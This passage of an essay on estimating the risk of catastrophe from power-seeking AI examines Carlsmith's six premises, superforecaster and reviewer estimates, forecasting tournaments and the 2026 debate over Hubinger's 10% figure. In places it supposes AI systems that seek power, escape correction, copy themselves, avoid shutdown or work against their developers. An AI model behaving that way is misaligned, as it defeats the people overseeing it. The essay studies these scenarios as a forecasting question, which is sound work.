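Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's premises. Their median probability that all six were true was 1%, but their median answers to the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this kind of gap, with the product five times lower than the direct estimate. Routes to catastrophe outside the six premises can't explain the gap, because the direct estimate was also for all six being true.

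However, a gap like this can appear even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Imagine three forecasters who assess two premises.

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The median answers to the premises multiply to 1%, but the median answer for the probability that both are true is 9%. The figures differ even though nobody has made a mistake, because A and B have different reasons for doubt, and taking the median for each premise separately combines their doubts.

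It would be more informative to compare the product of each forecaster's premise probabilities with her direct estimate, and Good Judgment's survey did ask the superforecasters whether the two differed. But even a clear difference wouldn't show which number was wrong, because a direct estimate of a remote catastrophe is the kind of answer that shifted so much in the public survey.

### Should each premise have a range?

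Carlsmith gives each premise in his main calculation a single probability. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates proposes giving each premise a distribution of possible values instead. Bates, a health economist, borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of alien civilisations. He argues that high and low values don't cancel out in multiplication. If one premise is at 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, even if every other premise is at 100%.

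Suppose an argument has three independent premises, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Premises at 90% | Share of cases | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same result as giving each premise a probability of 50%. But in half the cases, the risk is 0.9% or less.

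Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's premises. His version assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, has no 2070 deadline, and separates AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to do harm. He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for every premise and multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%.

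His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds from about 5,000 simulations, converted back into a probability. The ordinary average was roughly 10% to 15%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which includes the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070.

Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the premises are correlated, because it may combine one person's optimism about one premise with another person's pessimism about the next. If the premises in the three-premise example are either all at 90% or all at 10%, with equal chances, the average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, but half the cases have a risk of only 0.1%. Such correlation is plausible for AI, because dangerous systems may also be hard to stop if safe ones are hard to build.

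He also merged some of the premises, leaving four, to check whether the number of premises affected his result. The geometric mean barely changed. This is some reassurance about the simulation but little evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy, because he merged existing answers and didn't ask people the shorter set of questions.

Critics mostly objected to his use of the geometric mean. Suppose there are 800 worlds, 100 for each of the eight equally likely cases in the three-premise example. About 100 of the 800 will suffer a catastrophe, and 73 of those will be worlds where all three premises were at 90%. A person who doesn't know which world she is in should therefore put her risk at 12.5%, even though the typical world is much safer.

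To illustrate the problem with using the lower number, one critic described a risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't earns $5 on average, but someone using the 9% figure would refuse it.

The geometric mean is more defensible for combining several people's forecasts of one event. If three forecasters say 10%, 1% and 0.1%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary average is 3.7% and mostly reflects the highest forecast. Although Bates could say that his survey answers are forecasts of this sort, he treats the simulations as possible worlds, any of which might be the real one, so the critics are right to use the ordinary average.

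Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared much more about the distribution. He argues that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, a funder should spend more on finding out which. Giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI might be worth it if the risk is high, but would be a waste if it is low. He thinks the most useful question to study is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, because the answer would do most to show whether the risk is high or low. His argument is a good reason to look at the range behind Carlsmith's 5%, but a funder still has to act on the average until somebody has the answer.

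## Did the numbers make disagreement more productive?

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, or about one in five million, and Nate Soares gave the highest, above 77%. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less, so Carlsmith's 5% was a little above the middle of the group.

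Readers could tell from the reviewers' prose that Thorstad was unworried and Soares alarmed. Carlsmith wanted to learn more than that from the numbers, and for his purpose the probabilities of the separate premises matter more than the totals. The table compares his estimates with those of Thorstad and three other reviewers: Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; Christian Tarsney, a philosopher; and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

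| Premise | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Tarsney | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 75% | 30% | 55% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 0.1% | 15% | 50% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| 5. Nearly everyone disempowered | 0.5% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 95% |
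| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 5% | 65% |

Kokotajlo's premises multiply out to a probability about two million times Thorstad's. Yet the two almost agree on when people will be able to build APS systems, and they agree exactly on whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's on premise 3 and 190 times Thorstad's on premise 5. The other four premises together contribute a factor of only about 14, so Thorstad and Kokotajlo could skip arguing about timelines.

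In his comments, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. In his 2026 paper, he disputes instrumental convergence, which is closely related to the premise on which his probability had differed most from everyone else's. This is the kind of productive disagreement Carlsmith hoped for, though Thorstad might well have disputed the same step if nobody had asked him for a percentage.

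Garfinkel reached a low total without any extreme answers. He gave a lower probability than Carlsmith on five premises and the same one on the other, and his probabilities multiplied to 0.4%. He thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Tarsney's total was close to Carlsmith's, but he was more pessimistic about building safe systems and more hopeful that deployed systems wouldn't do a trillion dollars of damage.

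Reviewers can differ even more on the premises and still reach the same total. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous reviewer both gave a total of 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but gave 95% to premise 4, the trillion dollars of damage. The anonymous reviewer gave 90% to feasibility and 10% to the damage.

Some of the disagreement may come from how people read the premises. On the last premise, answers ranged from 98% to far below 0.1%, and the anonymous reviewer who gave the lowest answer may have misread it. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 50%, because he thought AIs that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned and might have better values than humans. Others wanted clearer definitions of planning and strategic awareness.

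Soares didn't use the six premises as written. He gave 95% to something like premise 3, assuming only that APS systems were feasible, and another 95% to everything after it. Kokotajlo gave probabilities for all six, but their product is 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He shared the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

The superforecasters whom Good Judgment recruited completed nearly the same survey. They first answered alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, which still employed Carlsmith, paid for the project. The table gives the superforecasters' median for each premise and the running product.

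| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Nearly everyone disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

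The superforecasters gave 1% when asked directly about all six premises together. That figure alone doesn't show where they disagree with Carlsmith. They were more worried than he was on the first three premises, which include whether advanced AI is coming and whether it will be hard to make safe, and the product of their probabilities for those three is twice his. Their implied chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is not far below his. The largest disagreement is over whether such a disaster would grow until humanity loses control for good. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance, and the superforecasters give it 5%.

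Their agreement on the first premise may be weaker than it looks. In a separate question, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The definitions differ, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap. They also gave a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, so their low estimate of the risk by 2070 partly reflects an expectation that a catastrophe would come later.

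Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. He had read their arguments, and most hadn't changed his mind. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone on questions this distant, where superforecasters have less of a track record, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was even less inclined to defer on premise 6, which he considers largely an ethical question. But he accepted that he had to move a little, because he would have become more confident if their estimates had been higher.

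Some invented figures show why. Suppose Carlsmith starts at 5% and would move up to 7% if the superforecasters gave a higher number than his. If he thinks a higher and a lower number are equally likely, he must drop to 3% on seeing a lower one, because the average of his possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must equal his current estimate. If he is 80% sure their number will be lower, he only has to drop to 4.5%. So he had good reason to update only slightly if he expected the result, though he admits that he made no explicit forecast of it beforehand.

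He also thought good forecasters may do better mainly because they weigh familiar considerations well. If so, their written reasons might not persuade him even when their numbers deserved his attention.

### The tournament and the attempt to find the cause

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring such people together. It had 169 participants. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, they worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They also had to predict what other participants would say, which should have encouraged them to understand their opponents. Their medians for human extinction through AI were:

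| By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Individual estimates varied far more than the medians did. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero estimate for 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Thorstad's figure for Carlsmith's premises would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

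Karger and colleagues found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. One participant later disputed the idea that people had argued in depth and still disagreed. In that participant's group "barely any arguing happened", and most superforecasters hadn't engaged closely with the case for AI risk. If this was common, the tournament provides little evidence about what sustained argument can do.

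A smaller project in April and May 2023 addressed much of that complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned about it, all of them domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, held video calls and summarised each other's views, mostly accurately. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

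The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap between estimates by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

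A crux can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20%, thinks it 80% likely that evaluators will find those abilities by 2030, and would lower her estimate to 10% if they didn't. A sceptic who thinks the discovery only 20% likely expects her estimate to fall. If they agreed on how likely the discovery was, neither could expect the answer to narrow the gap between them, however much it would change their estimates.

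The project did explain much of what divided the groups. Both thought AI would very probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). Their median probabilities for a cluster of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% and 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

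These differences reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. A reader of the results noticed that this group had listed "non-extinction requires many things to go right" first among its reasons, but the sceptics left it out when they summarised the group's position. Soares and Lifland had made the same point in criticising Carlsmith's premises, and the sceptics had apparently not taken it in after eight weeks.

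Another reader concluded, more harshly, that if skilled forecasters still put the risk at one in a thousand after considering the argument, it is probably too weak to justify an estimate of 20%. This objection deserves some weight because long arguments about the future are often wrong. But it holds only if the sceptics' forecasting skill extends to questions like this one, which was part of what the groups disagreed about.

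Other methods can also show where people disagree, without asking anyone for probabilities. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The superforecasters' numbers show that much of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about the same kinds of questions, and also show how large it is.

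Unfamiliarity may explain some scepticism. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned knew the fewest ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. But only about a tenth of those he contacted replied, and people may read about AI safety because they are already worried. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for the views of sceptics who had spent 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side.

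### Could their track records settle it?

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of that progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and the experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

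This supports the experts' views on the speed of AI progress, but not their estimates of extinction. The experts were no more accurate overall, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Good Judgment's superforecasters were also more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, so another surprise about AI progress wouldn't affect their main disagreement with him. The next large batch of tournament questions closes in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

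### Carlsmith's later estimate

Carlsmith had already raised his estimate above 10% in May 2022. His latest public estimate is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which he wrote before starting work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thinks the technology that such companies are building has "a significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. In 2021 he had offered numbers as an improvement on "significant risk", but "double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%. The new estimate also has no deadline and no separate premises, so comparing it with the old 5% doesn't show how much his view of the original argument has changed.

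Carlsmith explains why he has become more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and concluded that it depended on either being lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. People would be lucky if the job turned out not to need rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, under heavy commercial and geopolitical pressure, they would have to rely on AIs that might be working against them and whose work they could check less and less well. These reasons bear mostly on premise 3 of the old argument, which concerns whether developers can build safe systems. They can't explain why his estimate first rose above 10%, because that happened more than three years earlier.

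In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses hypothetical percentages to illustrate incentives, not to update his earlier estimates. He imagines a race between two countries in which extinction has a 50% chance if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Given these figures, a country might want to rush if its rival does, but hold back if its rival holds back. The numbers are useful here because a critic can change one and see whether the incentive changes too, whatever anyone thinks the real risk is.

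Readers who think that AI progress has settled the first two of the 2021 premises can see roughly what follows. *As an illustration only, and not an estimate of Carlsmith's*, setting both to 100% and leaving his other numbers alone gives:

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

The same change raises the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.3%, and Thorstad's from about 0.00002% to 0.00015%. Most of the disagreement therefore remains even if progress is fast.

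The probabilities of the other premises might also change, however. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covered worlds in which APS systems arrive at any time up to 2070. If the systems arrive early, researchers have had less time to learn how to make them safe, and there are more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. On the other hand, visible misbehaviour in weaker systems might prompt governments to act before a trillion-dollar disaster. A reader who updates only the first two probabilities is assuming that the evidence that settled them is irrelevant to the rest.

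### "Low" risk and 10% in 2026

In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% while publicly backing Coxon. Yet Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words such as "low", and Hubinger considers today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He worries about future AI that becomes far more capable by repeatedly improving itself.

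Someone could believe both statements without contradiction, because a company's rating concerns particular models that exist now, while Hubinger's figure covers every AI that anyone builds over ten years. In an invented example, if the risk were 0.1% in the first year and doubled every year, the first year's risk could be called "low", but the total would reach about 12% within seven years. Only Hubinger's figure lets a reader see how much worse the later years must be.

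The number changed as people repeated it. Maxwell (2026) left "over" out of the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, and presented the figure as the chance "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger had meant it that way, his overall estimate would be lower, because it would also account for the possibility that people put safeguards in place.

Others described the risk without giving numbers. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term. Nobody can tell from this whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger. Even a percentage wouldn't have settled it, because people can lose control without going extinct, and "very near term" is presumably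 shorter than a decade.

With his 10% estimate, Hubinger showed people far outside the field how worried he was, but he also started an argument about whether he should have given a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public would take 10% from someone in Hubinger's position as an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting such events. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case against using these forecasts in policy. Because Hubinger gave a single figure for the whole decade, Gold could dispute his standing to give it but had no particular premise to dispute.
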